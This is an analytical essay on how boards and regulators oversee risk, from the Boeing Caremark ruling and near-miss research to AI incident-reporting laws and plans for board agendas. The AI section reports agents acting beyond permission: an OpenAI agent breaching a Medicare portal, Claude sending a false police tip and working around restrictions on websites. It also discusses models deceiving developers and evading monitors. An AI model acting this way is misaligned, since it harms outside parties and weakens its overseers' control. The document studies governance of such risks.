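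This time Boeing's board had plenty of reports. Directors discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders who sued filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own papers about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft and poor record-keeping. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August.

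Under the ruling, a report counts as a red flag only if the directors saw it, it resembled what later went wrong, and it pointed to lawbreaking or serious harm so clearly that only someone consciously neglecting their duty would ignore it. Ordinary business risks, such as a shortage of experienced workers, generally don't count. On this view, most of the 95 pages showed that the reporting system was working.

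The directors' papers on "stamping" show how demanding this test is. Boeing's workers stamp a manufacturing step to certify that they completed it properly, and some had stamped steps incorrectly. In 2022 managers told the directors that they had studied the causes and introduced new training. In 2023 they reported that violations had stayed steady since 2021 and their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn considered this a continuing risk that managers were addressing rather than a red flag that required the board to step in.

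The directors had read that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent Boeing letters and notices about compliance. These warnings were more closely related to the accident, because the workers who removed the bolts had not recorded doing so. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters and notices were about, so these warnings did not count as red flags either. A vague report can therefore protect directors better than a precise one, at least if nobody asks what it refers to.

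### Does the law reward reports more than their use?

The ruling gives good reasons not to treat a large number of warnings as proof of guilt. If every candid report could become evidence of disloyalty, directors might prefer to receive fewer, though this is an inference. Judges also know the outcome, and they are poorly placed to decide afterwards how many aircraft a factory should have built each month. Many of the warnings, such as those about debris, had no known connection to the missing bolts.

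The content of the board papers, as well as their volume, helped Boeing's directors win the case. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) points out that the papers recorded who was responsible for each problem, what managers thought had caused it and what they were doing about it. But the directors did not have to show that any of this was working. Delaware law now gives boards a strong reason to obtain reports and record a response, and a much weaker one to find out whether the response helps.

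That may be reasonable for a rule about personal liability, since few people would join a board if they had to pay for every failed remedy. It also means that winning in court is poor evidence that a board divided its scrutiny well. Directors could hear about stamping for three years, do no more than note managers' plans, and still be acting in good faith.

The law may not be settled. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, contrast the ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. There, another Delaware judge accepted a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag and said several weaker warnings could together amount to one. She also thought taking a year and a half to end an illegal practice might be bad faith. The bank's directors had allegedly delayed so they could find a way to replace the lost revenue, and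 nobody showed that Boeing's directors had done anything similar.

Boeing's reforms seem to have changed how the board reacts to an accident. The safety committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more the following week, and some of its members planned to join a factory inspection, which took place on 18 January. The reforms' effect on manufacturing is harder to judge. The FAA's audit after the accident identified 97 alleged rule violations, but we don't know how many defects the new system had prevented.

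### Why near misses reassure people

A false stamp or a positive listeria test usually harms nobody, so directors who hear about a long run of them may conclude that the company copes well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, defined a near miss as an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. They argued that people classify near misses as successes and so learn little from them.

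In one experiment, people judged a manager who had launched a spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. The decision was the same in every version, but the outcome differed. Some read that the mission went well, some that the flaw caused a problem but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission, and others that the craft was lost. Those who read about the lucky escape rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the trouble-free mission.

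In the other main experiment, participants decided for themselves whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous conditions. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses were more willing to take the risk. If the data already give the chance of failure, a few near misses are no reason to think it is lower.

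Boards seldom know the true probability of an accident, so a near miss can sometimes be good evidence of how large the risk is. If a pressure valve opens as designed and prevents an explosion, directors learn that the valve works. They get no such reassurance from a leak that failed to ignite only because no vehicle was passing.

How a report describes a near miss also matters. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin in which people underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. A report to a board should therefore state what prevented the harm and whether the same thing would prevent it again.

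### Four hundred reports and eight meetings

Reporting every near miss would make the important ones hard to find. Suppose a company's employees file 400 safety reports a year, of which eight are serious (the numbers are invented). The board meets eight times a year and needs half an hour to examine a report properly. Managers can send the board every report or screen them first. Under a loose screening rule, they forward six of the serious reports and a tenth of the harmless ones. Under a strict rule, they forward four and a hundredth, respectively.

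| | Everything | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reports that reach the board | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms | 392 | about 39 | about 4 |
| Reports per meeting | 50 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Time to examine them all | 200 hours a year | 22.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Serious reports examined if the board has one hour per meeting | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4 |

The last row assumes that directors can't tell from a summary which reports are serious, so they choose at random. With an hour per meeting, they can examine 16 reports a year. Under the strict rule, they find almost twice as many serious problems as under the loose one, even though it stops half of the serious reports from reaching them. The board that receives everything finds about one serious problem every three years, even though its record of reports received looks impressive.

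If the board can find almost two hours per meeting, it will examine 30 of the 45 reports from the loose rule and find four serious ones, as many as with the strict rule. With more time, the loose rule is better. Examining all 45 reports uncovers two more serious problems than the strict rule but takes 18.5 extra hours, which would be well worth it in a chemical plant.

A company can also screen twice. Suppose an internal auditor or a safety committee examines the 45 reports and sends ten to the board, including five of the six serious ones. The board then needs less than 40 minutes per meeting to examine five serious problems, which is better than it can do in an hour with either rule alone.

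Whoever screens the reports has a lot of power over what the board knows. Directors can check the screening by reading a random sample of the rejected reports, but a small sample will probably miss any serious ones. Under the strict rule, a sample of 20 of the 392 rejected reports has only a 19 percent chance of including a serious one, while a sample of 100 has a 69 percent chance. Screening by someone who doesn't answer to the managers involved is probably a better safeguard.

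### Reporting rules for AI

An AI developer can often keep an incident to itself, because outsiders cannot see what happens in its tests. Reporting laws are meant to create what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm where none would arise naturally. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union has its own rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
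|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
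| Whistleblower protection | Employees who report violations, and some who report catastrophic risks | None in the act itself | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". That term means dangers such as AI-assisted weapons or uncontrolled cyberattacks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of damage in a single incident. The fourth kind, which doesn't require injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls,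 outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also requires some warnings to reach directors. Developers with revenue above $500m must let certain safety staff report serious dangers anonymously within the company, and must give the person who reported a monthly update. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone a report accuses. This addresses the gap at Boeing, where employees could not reach the board. But the law has no similar rule for the incident reports that developers send to the state, so a developer could comply without telling its directors about those.

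Quarterly updates can also delay warnings. If directors receive their update on 30 June, a warning raised on 1 July could wait until the end of September to reach them.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes the reporting channel but finds several gaps. The protections don't cover contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. An employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law has to judge whether it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is very hard to estimate for a new technology. A company that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, although the employee can also sue. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing.

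New York's final act mostly uses the same definitions. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the governor's version as starting the 72-hour reporting clock only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the final law works the same way, a slow investigation also postpones the deadline, so the deadline may be less strict relative to California's than it looks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts. The loss of whistleblower protections may matter less than it seems, because New York's general law already protects people who report a significant danger to even one person, according to LawAI.

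Oversight offices also need staff to read what developers send. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that New York's office had just hired its first full-time employee. The state opened its online portal for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

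Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California officials may share them with the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, legislators will also receive an annual summary that doesn't name companies. Because most of the definitions of an incident require death, injury or enormous damage, the summary could show few or no incidents even in a year when AI agents repeatedly broke into other people's systems. This might reassure a lay legislator, just as BP's injury rate reassured its directors.

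### Two late reports

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

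In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026) that the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

SB 53 was in force when both incidents happened, but on the public facts it probably did not require a report of either. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1bn, and neither account describes a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. New York's act uses similar definitions, so it probably would not have covered them either. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes some violations of fundamental rights, but it is doubtful that it would apply to events in Australia and Philadelphia. Even the break-in at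 Hugging Face may have fallen short of California's thresholds.

A simpler rule would have covered both cases: a company that finds its AI has acted without permission on someone's computer system must tell the system's owner within 72 hours. How much time this would have saved depends on when the companies found out. If OpenAI knew in June, the Australian government would have heard almost three months earlier. In Philadelphia, part of the nine-week delay came before Anthropic had noticed anything. If detection took seven of those weeks (an invented figure), the rule would have cut the delay only to about seven and a half weeks. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have had to check sooner what its models were doing online.

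The main harm from a late report may be what happens before it arrives. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026), Anthropic described other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction. The company responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If it had discovered the false tip in July, it could have suspended access then and prevented any later cases of the same kind. But an employee who saw only one harmless message in a spam folder might well have treated it as a near miss that needed no action.

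### What a reporting rule needs

The evidence supports defining a reportable event by what the system did, such as acting on someone else's computer without permission, rather than by how much harm resulted. If people judge severity by the outcome, they will tend to leave out events where only luck prevented harm. The drawback is more reports, so the rule also has to say who screens them. That person should be able to reach the directors without going through the managers whose work is in question, and the most urgent reports should not have to wait for the next quarterly update.

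When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company has an incentive not to look for incidents. A rule could also set a deadline for detection, for example by requiring staff to review everything an agent with live internet access does within a week of the activity. This would cost more than a reporting deadline, and nobody has shown how many incidents it would catch. Monitoring software could do much of the reviewing, as long as somebody tests what it misses.

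Directors need a fixed list of figures that managers must send them even when the news is bad. The cases of Blue Bell and Boeing before 2019 are good evidence for this, though we know about them only because people died. The second Boeing case suggests that directors also need a rule for what happens after a report arrives. Each serious warning should have a named person responsible, a date and a measure of success, and should return to the board for a decision if two reports in a row show no improvement. Boeing's stamping problem would have met that condition in 2023. A decision on stamping might not have kept the bolts in place, since the workers there had made no record at all, but the directors would have had to choose between slowing production, spending more on the problem and accepting the risk in writing.

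## How can overseers keep time for risks that nobody is pressing?

A board can receive honest figures and clear warnings and still run out of time to discuss them. Someone, such as a regulator, a customer or a journalist, usually presses for a decision on urgent matters, but nobody presses for one on a slow decline in how much misbehaviour a company's monitors catch. If the chair leaves that decline until the end of each meeting, the board can put off discussing it for years.

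Companies seldom make time for neglected risks by holding longer or more frequent board meetings, and Shapira and colleagues give several reasons why. Outside directors have other jobs, and nearly all S&P 500 companies now pay them a fixed fee, so an extra meeting earns them nothing. Their attention fades in long meetings. Directors who met every fortnight might start managing the company instead of overseeing it, and they could easily spend the added hours on the same topical subjects as before.

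Software doesn't make much room on the agenda either. If there are twelve subjects for five places, an AI tool may summarise all twelve, but the directors must still leave out seven. A tool that scans company records for irregularities will give them even more to choose from.

### How hospital boards spend their time

The closest evidence on reserved time comes from hospitals. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 19 studies of hospital managers and boards. In a survey of more than 700 American hospitals, high-performing hospitals were more likely than low-performing ones to have boards that spent at least 20 percent of their time on the quality of care. In another survey, hospitals whose boards spent more than 25 percent of their time on it scored better on a quality index. Most boards in both surveys spent less than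 that.

The review also summarises a study of 490 hospitals that compared death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

| Board practice | Mortality score where boards did this | Mortality score where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Including a specific item on quality in board meetings | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Having a quality committee | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Educating board members about quality | 7.0 | 6.9 |
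| Taking part in checking doctors' credentials | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. But if the agenda item caused the whole difference in its row, it would prevent about a quarter of these deaths, which is hard to believe. Well-run hospitals probably both discuss quality and lose fewer patients. All but one of the 19 studies looked at a single point in time, so they can't separate the two explanations. Reserving time looks promising, but these studies don't show how much a board needs.

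### Fewer mandatory items

Shapira and colleagues would free up time by reducing what boards are required to oversee. Each regulator adds duties in its own field, and none is responsible for the total. Under the proposal, regulators would still tell companies how to behave, for example to protect users' privacy, but would stop requiring the board to be involved. One company might then leave cybersecurity to its security chief, while another discussed it at every board meeting. Courts would step in afterwards if directors had ignored a critical risk.

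Some mandates probably waste time. After a series of fraud scandals, American regulators required the boards of hospitals in Medicare to approve the criteria for doctors' credentials. Hospitals whose boards took part in credentialing had no lower mortality than other hospitals, but the rule may still be useful if it prevents fraud.

The obvious reply is that regulators created many of these mandates because boards had neglected the risks. At Blue Bell, food safety rules governed the company's conduct but let the company decide the board's role, much as Shapira and colleagues recommend. The directors did not discuss listeria until a recall had begun, and a court did not criticise them until four years after the deaths. Shapira and colleagues themselves describe Delaware's oversight duty as largely toothless before 2019, and they regret a 2025 legal change that makes it harder for shareholders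 to obtain directors' emails.

Repeal also wouldn't determine who gets the time it frees. In many companies, the lead independent director, who is supposed to balance a chair from management, can advise on the agenda but not approve it. Some chief executives may like an overloaded board because it asks fewer questions. Shapira and colleagues want companies to disclose who controls the agenda, which would be useful whether or not regulators repeal anything.

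A milder reform would give every board mandate a review date, after which it lapses unless the regulator shows that it is still useful. Regulators could do this without coordinating with each other. Nobody seems to have compared boards before and after a repeal, so the benefit of either reform is a guess.

### Checklists

Research ethics boards almost never skip consent, but they often skip the comparison of risk and benefit. Charles Lidz, who led the study of recorded meetings, suggested to Relias Media that the chair keep a checklist and make sure members settle each criterion before moving on. Staff could handle consent forms and privacy under a written policy, with the chair reviewing their work. If consent took 7 of the 21 minutes in an average review (the 7 is invented), giving it to staff would leave members 21 minutes for everything else instead of 14.

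The MRCT Center's *Research Ethics Review* (2025), a guide for committees that review clinical trials, also spreads attention across topics. Consent is one of its nine sections and comes after the study team, the scientific question, the design and other ethical considerations.

People can also complete a checklist without thinking about the items on it. In *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*, Lidz said that some boards had checklists about vulnerable groups but never discussed why a study excluded those groups. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences treats completing the checklist and discussing its criteria as separate tasks. Paal (2016) told its IRB members that they would not have to complete the checklists but might have to address some of the criteria in the meeting.

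Trials of checklists in ethics review are hard to find. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found no controlled trials among its 198 papers. Ten years later, *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies* noted that there was still no established measure of how well ethics committees work.

Medical journals offer a rough comparison, because their reviewers also look for gaps in a study. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined two studies from one journal, covering 152 manuscripts. Papers whose reviewers used a checklist ended up 0.19 standard deviations better, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.61, so the checklist may have helped moderately or not at all.

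Still, a checklist takes almost no effort to use, and it seems well suited to criteria that members know but forget. It won't help with a risk that the people who wrote it never thought of.

### A committee for one subject

A dedicated committee has its own meetings, minutes and written duties, so its subject can't easily drop off the agenda. Three directors who meet for two hours every quarter add eight hours of discussion a year without using the full board's meeting time.

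Hospitals whose boards have a quality committee seem to do better. *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports death rates for six common conditions of 5.4 percent with a committee and 6 percent without one. Boards with a committee were also more likely to help set the agenda for their discussions of quality (49 against 33 percent), so they had not simply left the subject to the committee. AHRQ's *Several practices of hospital governing boards are linked to improved quality* adds that results were better still when the chief medical officer sat on the committee. But boards with a committee also used other good practices more often, so we can't tell how much the committee contributed.

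Company committees may leave the rest of the board knowing less. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, found that committees made up entirely of outside directors held 25 percent of all director meetings in 1996 and 45 percent in 2010. Where such committees did more of the work, outside directors made less profitable purchases of their own company's shares, which suggests they knew less about the company. Adams and colleagues think executives who attend a committee as non-voting guests have more reason to hold back information, because this is their remaining way to influence the decision. The study measured share prices and takeovers, so applying it to safety is an inference.

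SolarWinds, a software supplier to several US government agencies, had assigned cybersecurity to a board committee. According to Shapira and colleagues, the committee did not raise the subject with the full board in the two years before hackers used the company's software to reach government data. A simple rule might have helped, such as requiring each committee to bring its most serious unsolved problem to the full board twice a year.

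The choice of members may matter too. Journal of Management Studies' *Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?* describes research by Shelby Gai and Yo-Jud Cheng on people who serve on several boards. Oversight tended to be weaker when directors sat on the same kind of committee on every board, and stronger when they served on a mix. A safety committee might therefore benefit from including someone from the pay committee, who could also change a bonus that rewards managers for taking risks.

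### Examinations that managers can't predict

Even a good committee learns mostly from what managers bring to it. In a deep examination, by contrast, the board chooses the question and spends perhaps two hours with the records and the people who do the work. This is a small version of what McCubbins and Schwartz called police-patrol oversight.

If the board always picks the highest-ranked risks, managers will soon learn which subjects it never examines. Whoever prepares the ranking can also keep an awkward subject near the bottom. Choosing only by lot would avoid both problems but waste time on small risks, so it makes sense to combine the methods. Suppose a board keeps a list of twelve structural questions, and each year examines the two that rank highest and two drawn at random from the other ten. If the list and ranking stay the same, each of those ten has a 20 percent chance of being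 drawn in a given year and about a 49 percent chance of being drawn at least once in three years.

The board could hold the draw two weeks before the meeting. Staff would have time to collect records but hardly enough to fix a bad process, and directors could insist on records made before the draw.

Tests of such draws on company boards are hard to find, but in 2003 Brazil's federal government began holding public lotteries to decide which municipalities to audit. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan reported in 2018 that being audited had reduced later corruption by about 8 percent. Those audits could lead to prosecution, whereas a board's examination usually leads to nothing worse than an uncomfortable meeting, so it may change behaviour less.

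Using a lottery means giving up some discoveries. If a top-ranked subject has a 50 percent chance of revealing a serious problem and a randomly drawn one has a 20 percent chance (both figures are invented), the board makes 0.3 fewer discoveries per draw on average. But the lottery also lets the board check its ranking. If the drawn subjects keep revealing as many serious problems as the top-ranked ones, the ranking isn't much use.

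### Testing the overseers

More time won't help if overseers miss a serious problem in the papers they review. GAO tested this by asking three independent IRBs to approve a trial of a medical device that did not exist. GAO had also invented the manufacturer, the researcher and her or his medical licence. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reported that GAO had based the fake device on a real one that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had taken off sale.

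*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) told Congress that two of the three boards rejected GAO's proposal. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The third, Coast IRB, approved it seven to none after asking for a consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe." Coast had accepted GAO's false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a quick search of the FDA's online database would have cast doubt on it.

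GAO also created a fake IRB and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the fake IRB without checking whether its details were true. The department had three employees to process about 600 registrations and applications a month.

Coast corrected the wording of the consent form but let a false safety claim through, which fits the pattern in the recorded IRB meetings. The test is very weak evidence of how common such errors are, because GAO tried only three boards and chose ones with relatively light initial paperwork, which may also have been less careful than most. A more informative result is that two boards under the same rules avoided the mistake by asking for evidence.

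Coast's chief executive told BioWorld that IRBs are not required to check applicants' credentials. That is a fair defence of missing the fake medical licence, which none of the three boards questioned, but it doesn't explain why Coast approved the device without seeing any proof of the animal tests. The company also objected that the false submission had broken federal and state law, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that the FDA later found violations at Coast. Coast closed as a result of the test, and *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* notes that Coast's real trials had to move to other IRBs.

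A company could test its board more gently, once or twice a year, if the directors agree to this in advance. An internal auditor would remove an important section from a real board paper, such as the part on what a safety test did not cover, and note whether any director asks for it. The auditor would supply the missing section before the board decides anything, so no false statement enters the minutes. Two tests a year are too few to measure directors' vigilance precisely, but a board that misses four gaps in a row should probably change how it reads its papers.

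### A year on an AI company's board

Suppose the board of a frontier AI developer meets eight times a year, for five hours each time. It might reserve a fifth of those 40 hours for four two-hour examinations, one at every second meeting.

| Month | Chosen by | Structural question | What directors ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ranking | What share of our models' misbehaviour do the monitors miss, and is it growing? | Detection rates for planted violations, for each of the last three models |
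| May | Lot | Can anyone whose bonus depends on a release date overrule a safety objection? | Bonus terms, and all staff objections before the last two releases |
| August | Ranking | Which training runs and tests have no monitoring, and who can stop them? | A list of all runs, matched with the monitoring records |
| November | Lot | Which safety checks can our staff no longer do without our own AI? | The results of 20 checks that staff tried to repeat without it |

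Directors could read the papers together for 20 minutes, then spend 30 minutes hearing from the engineers who do the work, without their managers in the room. That leaves 40 minutes for questions and 30 to decide what to do. Each director should write down any concerns before the discussion starts.

The eight hours have to come from somewhere:

| Use of board time | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
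| Management presentations on products, sales and strategy | 12 | 8 |
| Finance, audit and contracts | 8 | 7 |
| Topical issues, such as lawsuits and incidents | 7 | 5 |
| Reports that the law requires the board to discuss | 5 | 5 |
| Pay and appointments | 5 | 5 |
| Formalities | 3 | 2 |
| Reserved examinations | 0 | 8 |

Half of the time comes from presentations, which managers can replace with papers that directors read beforehand. The board can approve minutes of past meetings and routine contracts in a single vote unless a director wants to discuss one. Losing two hours for topical issues is more serious. If five arise in a year, each gets an hour instead of 84 minutes, which could be too little for an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

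In a crisis, the reserved time will be the easiest to take. The board could let the chair postpone an examination to the next meeting but not cancel it, and require that the minutes include the reason. If the chair postpones it twice, the directors should hold an extra meeting for it.

### Did the reserved hours find anything?

Directors who have just spent two hours on a subject will probably think it was worthwhile. To check whether it was, the board needs a record made before the examination. The company secretary, who keeps the board's papers, can list what managers told the directors about the subject over the past year and what they plan to report at the next two meetings. A problem counts as a new discovery only if it is on neither list. Someone outside the company can then rate how serious each new problem is without knowing how the board found it.

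The lottery also lets the board compare examined and unexamined subjects fairly, because chance decides which of the ten lower-ranked subjects it examines. Suppose that over three years the board draws six subjects and finds a serious new problem in three of them. The eight subjects left undrawn each year make 24 cases over the same period, and the ordinary agenda reveals such a problem in one. If the examinations made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time, treating each subject in each year as independent. The top-ranked subjects don't belong in this comparison, because the board chose them for being risky.

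If the board finds serious problems about as often through its ordinary agenda as through the examinations, it should give most of the eight hours back to that agenda. It should keep a list of the items it stopped discussing and review them a year later. If the company has lost $10m on a contract that went through without debate, the directors should weigh that loss against the problems found through the examinations.
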